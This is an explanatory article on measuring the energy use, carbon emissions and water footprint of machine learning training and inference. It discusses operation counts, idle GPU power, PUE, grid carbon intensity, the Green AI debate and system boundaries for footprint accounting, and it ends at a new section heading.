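# The environmental cost of machine learning: measuring, choosing and judging its use of energy and computation

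## The quantities: computation, energy and emissions

Machine learning makes computer programs by fitting a mathematical model to data instead of writing the rules by hand. Spam filters, recommendation systems, some weather forecasts and today's chatbots all work this way. The models run on machines that draw electricity, give off heat that the building must remove (often with water) and eventually wear out. Together these make up the environmental cost of machine learning. Most estimates start from electricity, because carbon emissions and much of the water use scale with it, according to Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026) in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*. Making the chips and buildings causes further, "embodied" emissions, which must be calculated separately.

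### Training and inference

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training is the search for good parameter values. The computer runs an example through the model, compares the output with the right answer, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, adjusts them all slightly and moves on to the next example. Inference means running the finished model on a new input. The parameters no longer change, so one run takes very little computation compared with training, but that computation is repeated every time someone uses the model.

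Whether training or inference uses more energy depends on how much the model is used. Bahi and colleagues give a published estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. They describe training as the most energy-intensive single event in a model's life, but add that inference can use as much energy or more over years of use. When a research group trains a model for one paper and then stops using it, nearly all of the energy goes into training.

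Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They produce an answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the model for each, so long answers use more energy. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, using Qwen 3 32B, an open model, on a single Nvidia B200 chip. A conversational reply averaged 627 tokens and took 95 joules. An answer to a graduate-level science question, with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, averaged 7,035 tokens and took 2,192 joules. Energy rose 23-fold while tokens rose only 11-fold because long answers take up more memory, so the chip can work on fewer requests at once.

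### What the chip does

Nearly all of this work is the multiplication of large tables of numbers, called matrices. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, an online guide to running large models, describes a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". Most of the individual multiplications do not depend on one another, so a suitable chip can do thousands of them at once. A chip for this kind of parallel arithmetic is called an accelerator. The most common is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* calls a "highly parallel processor". Another is Google's TPU, which *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the same online guide, describes as a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory.

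While it runs a model, the chip fetches parameters from memory, multiplies and adds, and stores the results. Its arithmetic speed, the speed at which data reach the arithmetic units, or the amount of memory can limit its performance. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a short guide from the Belgian research institute imec, explains why the bottleneck changes during a single request to a language model. When the model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens together and uses each parameter many times per fetch, so arithmetic speed is the limit. When the model writes, the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each new token and does very little arithmetic with them, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time until more data arrive.

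The usual remedy is to process inputs together in a batch, so that one fetch of the parameters serves many users.

Programmers seldom write any of this themselves. They call a library of ready-made code, such as scikit-learn or PyTorch. When many people use a model at once, serving software such as vLLM or SGLang receives their requests, groups them into batches and passes them to the chip.

### Operations, time, energy and emissions

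Each of these four quantities after the first depends on everything that affects the one before it, plus something more, though people often use the four words interchangeably.

| Quantity | Unit | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | FLOP | the model and the input |
| Running time | seconds or hours | also the chip, the code and the settings |
| Energy | joules or kilowatt-hours | also the power the machine draws, busy or idle |
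| Emissions | grams of CO2 equivalent | also the building and the electricity grid |

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOPs. It uses FLOPs for an amount of work and FLOPS, with a capital S, for the number of operations per second. Many papers mix up the two terms.

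Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A machine that draws one watt for one second uses one joule, and 3,600 joules make one watt-hour.

Operation counts are popular because anyone can calculate them from a model's design without running it. But they are a poor guide to energy because they leave out the energy used to read data from memory. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 14 billion FLOPs. At two bytes per parameter, the model fills 14 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it for every pass. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that this read takes about 2.24 joules, assuming memory that uses 20 picojoules per bit.

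If eight people each want one token, a program that serves them in turn performs 112 billion operations and reads the parameters eight times, which uses 17.9 joules for memory. A program that puts the eight requests in one batch performs the same number of operations but reads the parameters once, which uses 2.24 joules. Real savings are smaller than eightfold because the chip must still do the arithmetic and read each user's own stored context, which a batch cannot share. Avoiding reads from memory outside the chip still matters, because fetching a byte from there takes roughly a hundred times the energy of fetching it from memory on the chip, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Across the models that Chung and colleagues tested, larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

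Part of that saving has to do with how long the chip spends waiting. A chip draws some power whenever it is on (static power) and more as its circuits get busier (dynamic power). If a chip draws 100 watts while waiting and 300 watts at full work, a program that keeps it fully busy for 10 seconds uses 3,000 joules. A second program that performs the same operations but spends another 10 seconds waiting for a slow disk uses 4,000 joules, a third more energy for the same computation.

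Real chips behave much like this. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. One common type, the L40S, drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and about 110 watts with a program loaded but doing almost nothing. In a controlled test, the power was still high after 2,048 seconds in this loaded but idle state. Among jobs of two hours or more, such idle stretches accounted for 10.7% of the energy the GPUs used while a program was loaded. For jobs that answered live requests, the share was 48%, because the model has to stay loaded between requests.

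Low utilisation is a milder form of the same waste, in which the chip is working but some of its arithmetic units are idle. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) timed layers of image-recognition networks, which slide a small filter across an image, on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. When they enlarged the filter and shrank the image to keep the operation count practically the same, the running time generally rose, because the chip can split work across an image more easily than work within a filter. In one test, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than the others, so adding a channel or two could make a layer faster even though it added arithmetic. These tests measured time, and energy use may not change in exact proportion.

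In a companion study, *Beyond FLOPs*, Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026) compared operation counts with energy use. They built a set of small models that detect duplicated program code and ran them all on the same test data. The model that used the most energy consumed 8,001 joules at 0.20 billion operations per pass. Another needed 2.4 billion operations per pass, twelve times as many, but consumed 4,423 joules. Across the whole set, they found no statistical link between operations and energy. On a second task, finding security flaws in code, they found a clear link, though with large exceptions. All of these models were small and ran on one machine, so the results don't imply that a giant model would use as little energy as a tiny one. More computation does generally mean more energy, but the study shows that operation counts can't reliably rank models of roughly similar size by energy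 use.

Time and energy also do not always rise and fall together. When Chung and colleagues spread a model over more B200 chips at the same batch size, the wait between tokens fell in 81% of cases, but the energy per token rose in every case. Time and energy are more closely related on a fixed machine. In the duplicate-code tests, the CPU drew nearly constant power, so its energy use was nearly proportional to running time, though researchers disagree about how far that holds for programming languages and serving software.

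### From watts to carbon

The basic calculation is a chain of multiplications:

**emissions = number of devices × average power × hours × PUE × carbon intensity**

*Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) uses this chain to estimate the emissions from training a model when its developer has disclosed only the GPU time. Suppose one chip draws an average of 300 watts for 10 hours. It uses 0.3 kilowatts × 10 hours = 3 kilowatt-hours. If the data centre has a PUE of 1.2, it uses 3.6 kilowatt-hours in total to run the chip. At a carbon intensity of 400 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the emissions are 1.44 kilograms.

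The calculation uses average power, which can be well below the rated power that manufacturers publish for each chip. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) reports a rating above 1,000 watts for Nvidia's B200. Raza and colleagues treat the rated power as an upper bound and assume that actual draw is 60–80% of it when they have no measurement. Even this can be too high for a mixed fleet. The university GPUs that Lei and colleagues monitored used only 41.6% of the energy they would have used at rated power around the clock, so multiplying the ratings by the hours in the month would have overstated the total by a factor of 2.4. Counting only the accelerators, on the other hand, leaves out the energy used by a server's ordinary processors, memory and fans.

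Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computers. The rest goes mostly to cooling and to losses in the electrical equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. In the Uptime Institute's annual survey, *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found an average of 1.52, with 1.3 or lower routine at recently built sites. At the average PUE, emissions in the example rise from 1.44 to 1.82 kilograms. They advise using PUE to follow one site over time or trends across many sites, but not to rank two or three buildings against each other, because climate and the need for backup equipment also affect it. PUE also doesn't measure whether the computers do anything useful, so a hall full of loaded but idle GPUs can have an excellent PUE.

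Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it varies more than any other factor a programmer is likely to take for granted. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives 2025 averages of 170 grams per kilowatt-hour for the European Union, 435 for the world, 530 for China and 695 for India, counting only carbon dioxide. At these averages, using the example's 3.6 kilowatt-hours would emit 0.61 kilograms of carbon dioxide in the European Union and 2.5 in India.

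Published figures for whole models show the effect. GPT-3 and BLOOM, an openly released model, have almost the same number of parameters. In the estimates that Bahi and colleagues collected, training BLOOM used 433 megawatt-hours, about a third of GPT-3's energy, but emitted 24.7 tonnes, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's 552. That is about 57 grams per kilowatt-hour for BLOOM and 429 for GPT-3. The two estimates rest on different methods, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Still, most of the gap in emissions comes from the electricity supply, so it isn't evidence that either model was better engineered.

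Different people control different parts of the chain. A programmer controls the hours, and to a large extent the number of devices and the power they draw, through the choice of model, code and batch size. The data centre's operator controls the PUE and decides which chips to install and how many to keep loaded for requests that may not come. Carbon intensity depends on which power stations supply the grid at that hour. A programmer or operator can change it only by moving the job to another place or time, although a company that buys clean power on contract may report a lower, "market-based" figure for the same electricity. An energy figure stays meaningful for longer than a carbon figure because the grid's carbon intensity changes over time. The IEA expects the world average to fall to 360 grams by 2030, which would cut the emissions of an unchanged program by 17%.

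Changing one factor in the formula can change the others. For example, a chip that finishes in half the time saves no energy if it draws twice the power.

Someone assessing a machine learning system first decides whether its computation is large enough to be worth counting, then sets the boundary, meaning what the figure will include. They measure the energy, or estimate it where they can't measure it, and use that figure to help choose the model, code and settings. They then check whether the total falls once people start using the more efficient system more often. Finally, they report the result in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation.

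## Deciding whether the footprint is worth counting

Measuring energy takes time, and many machine learning jobs use too little for the result to change anything. The best-known argument for measuring it routinely is *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), a position paper from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, revised in 2020.

### Red AI and Green AI

The paper "Green AI" blames competition for first place on public leaderboards, which usually list accuracy and leave out cost, for a roughly 300,000-fold increase in the computation behind the leading deep learning models between 2012 and 2018. It uses the term "Red AI" for research that relies on enormous amounts of computation to get better results. The returns diminish, because a steady gain in accuracy takes an exponentially larger model. Between two image-recognition networks, ResNet and ResNeXt, operations rose by almost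 35% and accuracy by 0.5%. Green AI is research that gets new results without using more computation, and ideally with less. The paper describes Red AI as valuable but too dominant, and offers Green AI as an option beside it.

Schwartz and colleagues had reasons besides emissions to care about computation. They wanted "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write a paper that a top conference would accept. But training Grover, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, took 256 of Google's TPU chips two weeks and cost an estimated $25,000, which few students could pay. They also wanted fair comparisons. If one method gets a thousand tuning attempts and beats a rival that got ten, readers can't tell whether the method or the tuning made the difference unless the paper reports both budgets.

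They summed up the cost of a research result, R, in one line:

**Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H**

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of examples in the training data, and H is the number of tuning runs, in which researchers train the model again with different settings. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Because the three terms multiply, a team that halves E but tries three times as many settings uses 50% more computation. Schwartz and colleagues called the equation a simplification. It leaves out the number of times training passes through the data and any differences in computation between settings.

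H is the easiest term to forget, since papers seldom report failed runs. Google researchers once trained more than 12,800 networks in one search for a better design. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a full account of one project, including the recorded power use of the GPUs that trained Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The final training runs took 1.49 million of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours. The other 82% went into trial settings, comparisons and failed runs, so counting only the final runs would understate the total about fivefold. In the team's previous study, which covered a simpler process, this other work took about half the total. Olmo 3 is one project at one institute, but Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis of company accounts that suggests a similar pattern at three large AI developers,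 where final runs took 10–23% of research computing.

The equation describes the resources needed to produce a research result, so it leaves out inference, the running of the model after release. For a widely used model, inference can take more energy than everything the equation includes. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) collects figures that big companies gave between 2019 and 2022, in which inference made up 60% of Google's machine learning energy, up to 70% of Meta's AI power use and 80–90% of demand for machine learning in Amazon's cloud.

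To show how little attention efficiency received, Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted what each presented as its main contribution. Accuracy was the aim of 90% of the papers at ACL (language), 80% at NeurIPS (machine learning in general) and 75% at CVPR (vision). Only 10% at ACL and 20% at CVPR argued for a new result on efficiency. The figure for NeurIPS was 55%, but according to a footnote, many of those papers contained mathematical results on how performance improves with the number of examples, which do not directly save electricity. With roughly 20 papers per conference, each paper accounts for about five percentage points. The imbalance is too large for that to matter, but the count describes research in 2019 and may not describe it now.

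### Why they chose operations

Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to report a measure of computation that would mean the same thing in any laboratory. Emissions, electricity use and running time all vary with the place or the machine. The number of parameters doesn't, but some designs do more computation per parameter than others. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, has more parameters than ResNet but needs far fewer operations. Schwartz and colleagues therefore chose the number of operations, though they acknowledged that it ignores memory use and the quality of the code. In 2019 they described operations as "strongly correlated" with running time. By 2020 they had changed this to "often correlated" and added that the count does not always follow energy use.

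Later measurements cast more doubt on using operation counts to estimate energy use. Fernandez and colleagues calculated how much energy it would take to process real logs of language model requests if the chip did every operation at its rated speed and power. They then estimated the actual energy from measurements on an Nvidia A6000 GPU. With the serving software vLLM, the energy was 27–64% above the calculation, depending on the log. With plain PyTorch, it was 103–507% above. The operation counts were the same for both programs, although PyTorch used up to 3.7 times as much energy as vLLM.

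Counting memory operations as well as arithmetic still does not give a reliable estimate of energy use. In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) used measurements for 13 language models on one type of chip. A formula that assigned a fixed amount of energy to each arithmetic operation and another to each memory operation missed the true energy per token by 39% on average. Their own formula missed by 12%, using separate terms for reading the prompt, going back over the stored context and producing the next token. Barba Roque and Cruz also found that a published formula that corrects for parallel work, originally tested on a 2019 laptop GPU, generally predicted running times that were too short on their much faster card, even after they refitted it.

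Operation counts are still useful. *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment* (2023) reports that they correlate strongly with the energy used in training, although the relationship was not linear and networks with the same count differed substantially in energy use. Operation counts also remain comparable when hardware changes, whereas a joule figure from a 2019 GPU is a poor guide to energy use on a 2026 one. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) argues that no single indicator is enough, because the ranking of two models can reverse from one indicator to another and authors can publish whichever makes their model look best. It is sensible to use operation counts to compare designs across laboratories and energy to judge a footprint. Where nobody can measure energy, Barba Roque and colleagues recommend running time as a better substitute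 than operation counts.

### The case against counting

The strongest objection to counting the footprint is that each use contributes so little. Masley's *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, a widely read post from 2025 (since revised), assumes that an average prompt uses 0.3 watt-hours. That agrees with the published estimates of 0.24 to 0.34 gathered in Adolf's *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (2026). After adding cooling, idle chips, training and hardware manufacturing, Masley estimates 0.28 grams of CO2 per prompt, about 1/150,000 of the average American's daily emissions. Skipping one flight to Europe saves as much CO2 as ten million prompts emit. Ritchie's *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* started from a figure ten times higher and still found that ten prompts a day would add only 11 kilograms a year, or 0.16%, to the average Briton's emissions.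 Diet, cars, home heating and flights contribute far more.

People often object that small amounts add up. Masley replies that emissions from everything else add up too. If chatbots make up 1/100,000 of each person's emissions, they make up about 1/100,000 of everyone's combined emissions.

This is sound advice for an ordinary chatbot user. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, likewise sees little sense in discouraging people from using chatbots and would rather they insulated their homes. But an average prompt is a poor guide to heavy use. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and tests software. An agent makes many requests for each task and rereads the accumulated history every time, so 95% of the tokens were stored context that the model had already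 processed. The paper's method, which counts the energy used for that rereading, estimated about 250 kilowatt-hours for the ten weeks. EcoLogits, an estimator that counts only the energy used for the output, gave about 10 kilowatt-hours.

Nobody has checked either method against metered energy use for histories this long. Even the low figure equals about 33,000 of Masley's prompts, or more than 470 a day, and the high one equals more than 800,000. At the average carbon intensity that Vartziotis and colleagues use for the United States, 384 grams per kilowatt-hour, the engineer's emissions were between 4 and 96 kilograms. The high figure is still much less than a car would emit, but it is no longer negligible, at about 3% of what an average American would emit in ten weeks on Masley's numbers.

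Other evidence also suggests that energy use per query varies widely. According to the IEA, video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, however, calculate that a typical agent request takes 13 times as much energy as a chat request, or 4.8 times if the system keeps the processed context in memory. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a few very long sessions dominate. For this reason, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) calls averages misleading without information about the range of queries and how the system runs. Ritchie makes an exception for people who generate a lot of high-quality video and audio, and considers AI's total energy demand a real problem.

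Masley's objection also addresses what one user should do, but developers make most of the decisions in this field, and each choice they make is repeated millions of times. The users of a chatbot can't switch it from plain PyTorch to vLLM, a change that saved up to 73% of the energy in Fernandez and colleagues' tests. If an engineer cut the energy per answer from 0.30 to 0.27 watt-hours, no user would notice, but at a billion answers a day the change would save 30 megawatt-hours a day. That is 11 gigawatt-hours a year, close to the 12.3 gigawatt-hours it took to develop the whole Olmo 3 family.

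Another objection is that electricity already has a price, so whoever runs a model has a reason to use less of it even if nobody counts the footprint separately. Schwartz and colleagues accepted in 2020 that rising costs give researchers a natural motive to be efficient. The motive is strong for the operator of a large service. At the household price Masley quotes for Washington, DC, the electricity for one prompt costs $0.000051, but an operator handling a billion prompts a day would pay $51,000 a day.

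The motive is weaker where the person who chooses the model doesn't pay the bill, as with a student on a university cluster. That may partly explain why the university GPUs in Lei and colleagues' study used so much energy while loaded but idle. The price of electricity also doesn't include the damage from its emissions unless a government taxes carbon or makes producers buy permits. Even an operator who cares only about money has to measure energy use, because a bill for a whole building doesn't identify the program that is wasting power.

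Some people would rather clean up the electricity than count it job by job. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises a study by Henderson and colleagues, who recommended running experiments in regions with clean grids, such as Quebec, and concluded that researchers need not give up computation-heavy AI. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) claim in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that four good practices together can cut the energy of training by up to 100 times and its CO2 emissions by up to 1,000 times. The IEA expects data centres to account for only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035, and finds that energy policy and energy technology affect total demand much more than any economic growth that AI brings.

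This argument supports cleaner grids better than it supports not counting. In Patterson and colleagues' figures, using less energy cuts emissions by a factor of up to 100, and cleaner electricity cuts them by a further factor of about ten, so doing one is no reason to skip the other. Clean electricity is also not always available when a data centre needs it. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States. Anyone who wants to move jobs to a cleaner grid still has to know which are large enough to be worth moving. Patterson and colleagues themselves ask authors to state emissions in their papers, so that researchers compete on more than accuracy.

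The last objection is that AI may do more good than harm. Masley expects most of its effect on the environment to come from how people use it, much as the effect of Google Maps comes from the driving it changes. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 terawatt-hours) of energy a year by 2035, or 3% of world final energy consumption. That is nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.

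The saving depends on removing barriers such as the shortage of digital skills at energy companies. In the same analysis, the IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4%, which might cancel the whole gain. A total for "AI" also doesn't help to judge a particular system. Sasha Luccioni, a co-author of the Fernandez study, told Dazed that "AI is just a blanket term" and compared the question to asking whether transport is good or bad. A program that saves fuel in a cement works doesn't justify a wasteful chatbot. Weighing a system's benefits against its footprint also requires knowing the footprint. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argues that no cost-benefit analysis of large general-purpose models is possible until their developers report computation, energy and carbon.

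### A screening calculation

The number of repetitions decides most of these disputes, and a rough calculation can take it into account before anyone installs a meter:

**footprint = energy per run × expected number of runs**

A run here means one training run or one query. For training, the number of runs must include tuning runs and failed runs. For a service, it is the number of queries over the period in question. If the number is uncertain, we can weight each possibility by its probability. A tool with a one-in-ten chance of receiving a million queries, and otherwise none, has an expected 100,000 queries.

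The energy per run can be estimated by multiplying the GPU's rated power by the running time, then doubling the result to account for the rest of the server and the building. Morrison and colleagues multiply measured GPU power by 1.74 for other equipment and by 1.2 for the data centre's overhead, a combined factor of about 2.1.

A student might train a small model on a 300-watt GPU in ten one-minute runs, including failures. Doubling that figure to 600 watts gives 10 watt-hours per run and 0.1 kilowatt-hours for the experiment. At 384 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the experiment emits 38 grams. By Masley's figures, that is as much as driving a car about 170 metres or using a laptop for a little over two hours. Spending an afternoon on the laptop to set up a power meter could therefore emit more than the experiment. Even a tenfold error would leave the total below half a kilogram, so a sentence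 stating the hardware and the hours is enough.

A service that answers a billion queries a day at 0.3 watt-hours each uses 300 megawatt-hours a day. At the same carbon intensity, it emits 115 tonnes of CO2 a day, or about 42,000 tonnes a year. If the per-query estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the true figure could be as low as 30 megawatt-hours a day or as high as 3,000, so an average borrowed from other services is not accurate enough. The operator should meter the machines continuously, keep separate figures for short answers, long reasoning and agent tasks, and let an outsider check the method. Cutting energy use by 1% would save 1.1 gigawatt-hours and about 420 tonnes of CO2 a year, which could easily justify an engineer's full-time work.

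Most work falls between these two.

| Work | Energy | CO2 equivalent | Reasonable effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten one-minute training runs | 0.1 kWh | 38 g | One sentence on hardware and hours |
| One engineer's coding agent, ten weeks | 10–250 kWh | 4–96 kg | An estimate from usage logs, given as a range |
| Final post-training runs, Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 4,600 kWh | 1.5 t | Power readings from software, with all trial runs included |
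| All development of Olmo 3 | 12.3 GWh | 4,251 t | Measured power for every stage, with carbon and water |
| A billion queries a day for a year | 110 GWh | 42,000 t | Continuous metering and an outside check |

The third row covers the steps that turn a general language model into one that follows instructions. At these later stages of the Olmo project, more than 91% of the computing went into development rather than the final runs, so the true figure is probably over ten times the one in the table. A screen that counted only the final runs would have put the work in too low a class.

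The effort put into measuring a footprint should also depend on whether anyone can act on the result. A large footprint that nobody can change needs little more than an honest estimate. More careful measurement is justified, even for a small footprint, when other people will copy the code. For example, the author of a popular library may use only a few watt-hours to test a default setting that then runs on thousands of users' machines. The expected number of runs has to include those users' runs.

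Two of the reasons *Green AI* gives for reporting computation apply however small the footprint is. Readers need to know the hardware and the hours to judge whether they have the resources to repeat an experiment, and they need the number of tuning runs to compare methods fairly. Anyone who claims that one method is more efficient than another also has to measure the difference, even if the whole experiment emitted 38 grams.

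A screening result also goes out of date. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten a year, but that major providers' active users tripled in one year and new uses take far more energy per task. A team that judged its pilot project's footprint negligible should recalculate it before opening the project to the public and whenever users start giving it a different kind of work.

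## Setting the boundary and converting energy into carbon and water

A footprint figure depends on its system boundary, meaning what it includes. Google has published both 0.10 and 0.24 watt-hours for a typical prompt to its Gemini assistant, using two different boundaries. Setting the boundary means deciding which runs to count, how much of the equipment around the chip to include, whether to include hardware manufacturing, and how to treat models that other people build from the original model. Converting the energy into carbon and water requires further choices, and the choice of carbon intensity alone can change the carbon figure several-fold.

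### Which runs to count

Developers who publish the energy used in training usually count only the final runs, which produced the released models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) also counted the earlier runs for the OLMo family of open language models, the predecessors of Olmo 3. For each run, they measured GPU power on one server more than once a second and multiplied it by the number of servers. The final runs emitted 312 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The 813 development runs, which tested settings, data mixtures and small trial models, emitted another 159 tonnes.

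Electricity emissions from development were therefore half those from the final runs, or a third of the total. Development accounted for 41% of GPU-hours. The later paper on Olmo 3 puts that earlier share at about half of all computation, but the 2025 figures don't support this, so the rise to 82% for Olmo 3 was steeper than the later paper suggests.

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) gave an earlier account of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*. They found that the final training run caused 37% of the emissions from the electricity used for the project's computing, and that a single trial model with 104 billion parameters caused another 23%.

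Even the 82% for Olmo 3 leaves out the computation Morrison and colleagues used to write part of the training data with other models. This took 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer and emitted 675 tonnes, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs. With development, data generation and hardware included, the total was 4,251 tonnes, of which the final runs made up 15%. A developer who downloads a ready-made synthetic dataset benefits from this kind of work without doing it, and there is no settled rule for how much of the dataset's footprint to assign to the new model.

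The final run alone is the right boundary for estimating the energy needed to repeat the training from a known recipe, but not for judging how much energy it took to create the model.

### The chip, the server and the building

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) show how much energy goes into equipment other than the accelerators. They metered the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini, added up the energy over a day or longer and divided it by the number of prompts. Their figure was 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in May 2025.

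| Component | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| The host computer's processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

Counting only the accelerators would have given 0.14 watt-hours. To imitate a typical laboratory test, Elsworth and colleagues also counted only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of the data centres, which gave 0.10 watt-hours. The full figure is 2.4 times as large, but 0.04 watt-hours of the difference comes from picking the best sites rather than from the boundary.

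*How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), a post by two of Google's senior engineers, estimates that the median prompt emits 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent and uses 0.26 millilitres of water under the full method, compared with 0.02 grams and 0.12 millilitres under the narrower one. One passage of the technical paper gives 0.01 grams and 0.15 millilitres for the narrower method, but the paper's table matches the post.

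The full boundary still excludes the internet connection, the user's device and the training of the model. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated the median in an unusual way. They averaged the energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. A small number of long or inefficiently served prompts use a disproportionate share of the energy, so the mean is probably higher than this median. In that case, multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would understate Gemini's total.

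Idle capacity can use a much larger share of energy than the 10% it uses at Google. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM for about 18 days on 16 rented GPUs, which answered requests one at a time as they arrived. The machines used 914 kilowatt-hours for 230,768 requests, or about 4 watt-hours each. Roughly 75% of that energy kept the model in memory while nobody was using it. A boundary that covered only active computation would have given about 1 watt-hour per request. Google has much heavier traffic and moves models between machines as demand changes, so its figure is a poor guide for a small service.

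In training, "idle" power can mean what servers draw just because they are switched on. On the cluster that trained BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues measured 27 kilowatts for cooling, storage and networks, another 64 when the servers were on without a job, and another 109 during training. They used the GPUs' rated power to estimate that the GPUs consumed 433 megawatt-hours, then added 257 for infrastructure and idle power. These figures seem to overlap, because a GPU's rated power already includes its idle power. Multiplying the measured total of 200 kilowatts by the 118 days of training gives 568 megawatt-hours, compared with their total of 690. The published estimate of emissions from electricity may therefore be about a fifth too high.

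A change of boundary can also be mistaken for a change in actual emissions. The 2025 OLMo account multiplied GPU power by the data centre's PUE and left out the rest of the server. The Olmo 3 account added a factor of 1.74 for that equipment. Reported emissions rose more than eightfold, from 493 tonnes to 4,251. Without the new factor, they would have risen fivefold, to about 2,500 tonnes.

### Manufacturing the hardware

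An accountant has to spread a chip's embodied emissions over its useful life:

**embodied emissions per hour = manufacturing emissions ÷ (hours of life × share of time in use)**

Luccioni and colleagues assumed that manufacturing a server similar to theirs emits 2,500 kilograms of CO2 equivalent, and that each of its eight GPUs adds 150 kilograms. The total is 3,700 kilograms per server, or about 463 per GPU. They also assumed that the machines last six years and are in use 85% of the time, which gives about 0.010 kilograms per GPU-hour. Morrison and colleagues adopted the same 463 kilograms but assumed four years of continuous use, which gives 0.013. The difference of about a quarter comes entirely from the assumed hours of use. If a laboratory kept its GPUs for four years but used them 40% of the time, the figure would be 0.033 kilograms per hour of use.

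For BLOOM, manufacturing added 11.2 tonnes. Together with idle power, it raised the footprint of the final training run from 24.7 tonnes to 50.5. Manufacturing was 22% of that total, compared with 4% for Olmo 3, mainly because BLOOM used cleaner electricity. BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where generating electricity emitted 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, while generating Olmo 3's electricity in Texas emitted 332. With Texan electricity, manufacturing would have been about 5% of BLOOM's total. As grids get cleaner, a boundary that includes only operation will leave out a growing share of the footprint.

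These manufacturing figures are rough. Luccioni and colleagues treated 150 kilograms as a lower bound for one GPU and could not include network switches or cooling equipment. The OLMo accounts apply the same number to a newer chip. Morrison and colleagues say GPU makers don't disclose the environmental impact of their products.

Whole companies face the same choice of boundary. Corporate accounts divide emissions into three "scopes": fuel the company burns itself (scope 1), electricity it buys (scope 2), and everything else in its supply chain and the use of its products (scope 3). Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, reported that Google's operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025. The trade site PPC Land reported that emissions from Google's AI supply chain, which includes making the hardware, rose by 25%. Google's total emissions reached a record, according to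 Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

### Models made from other models

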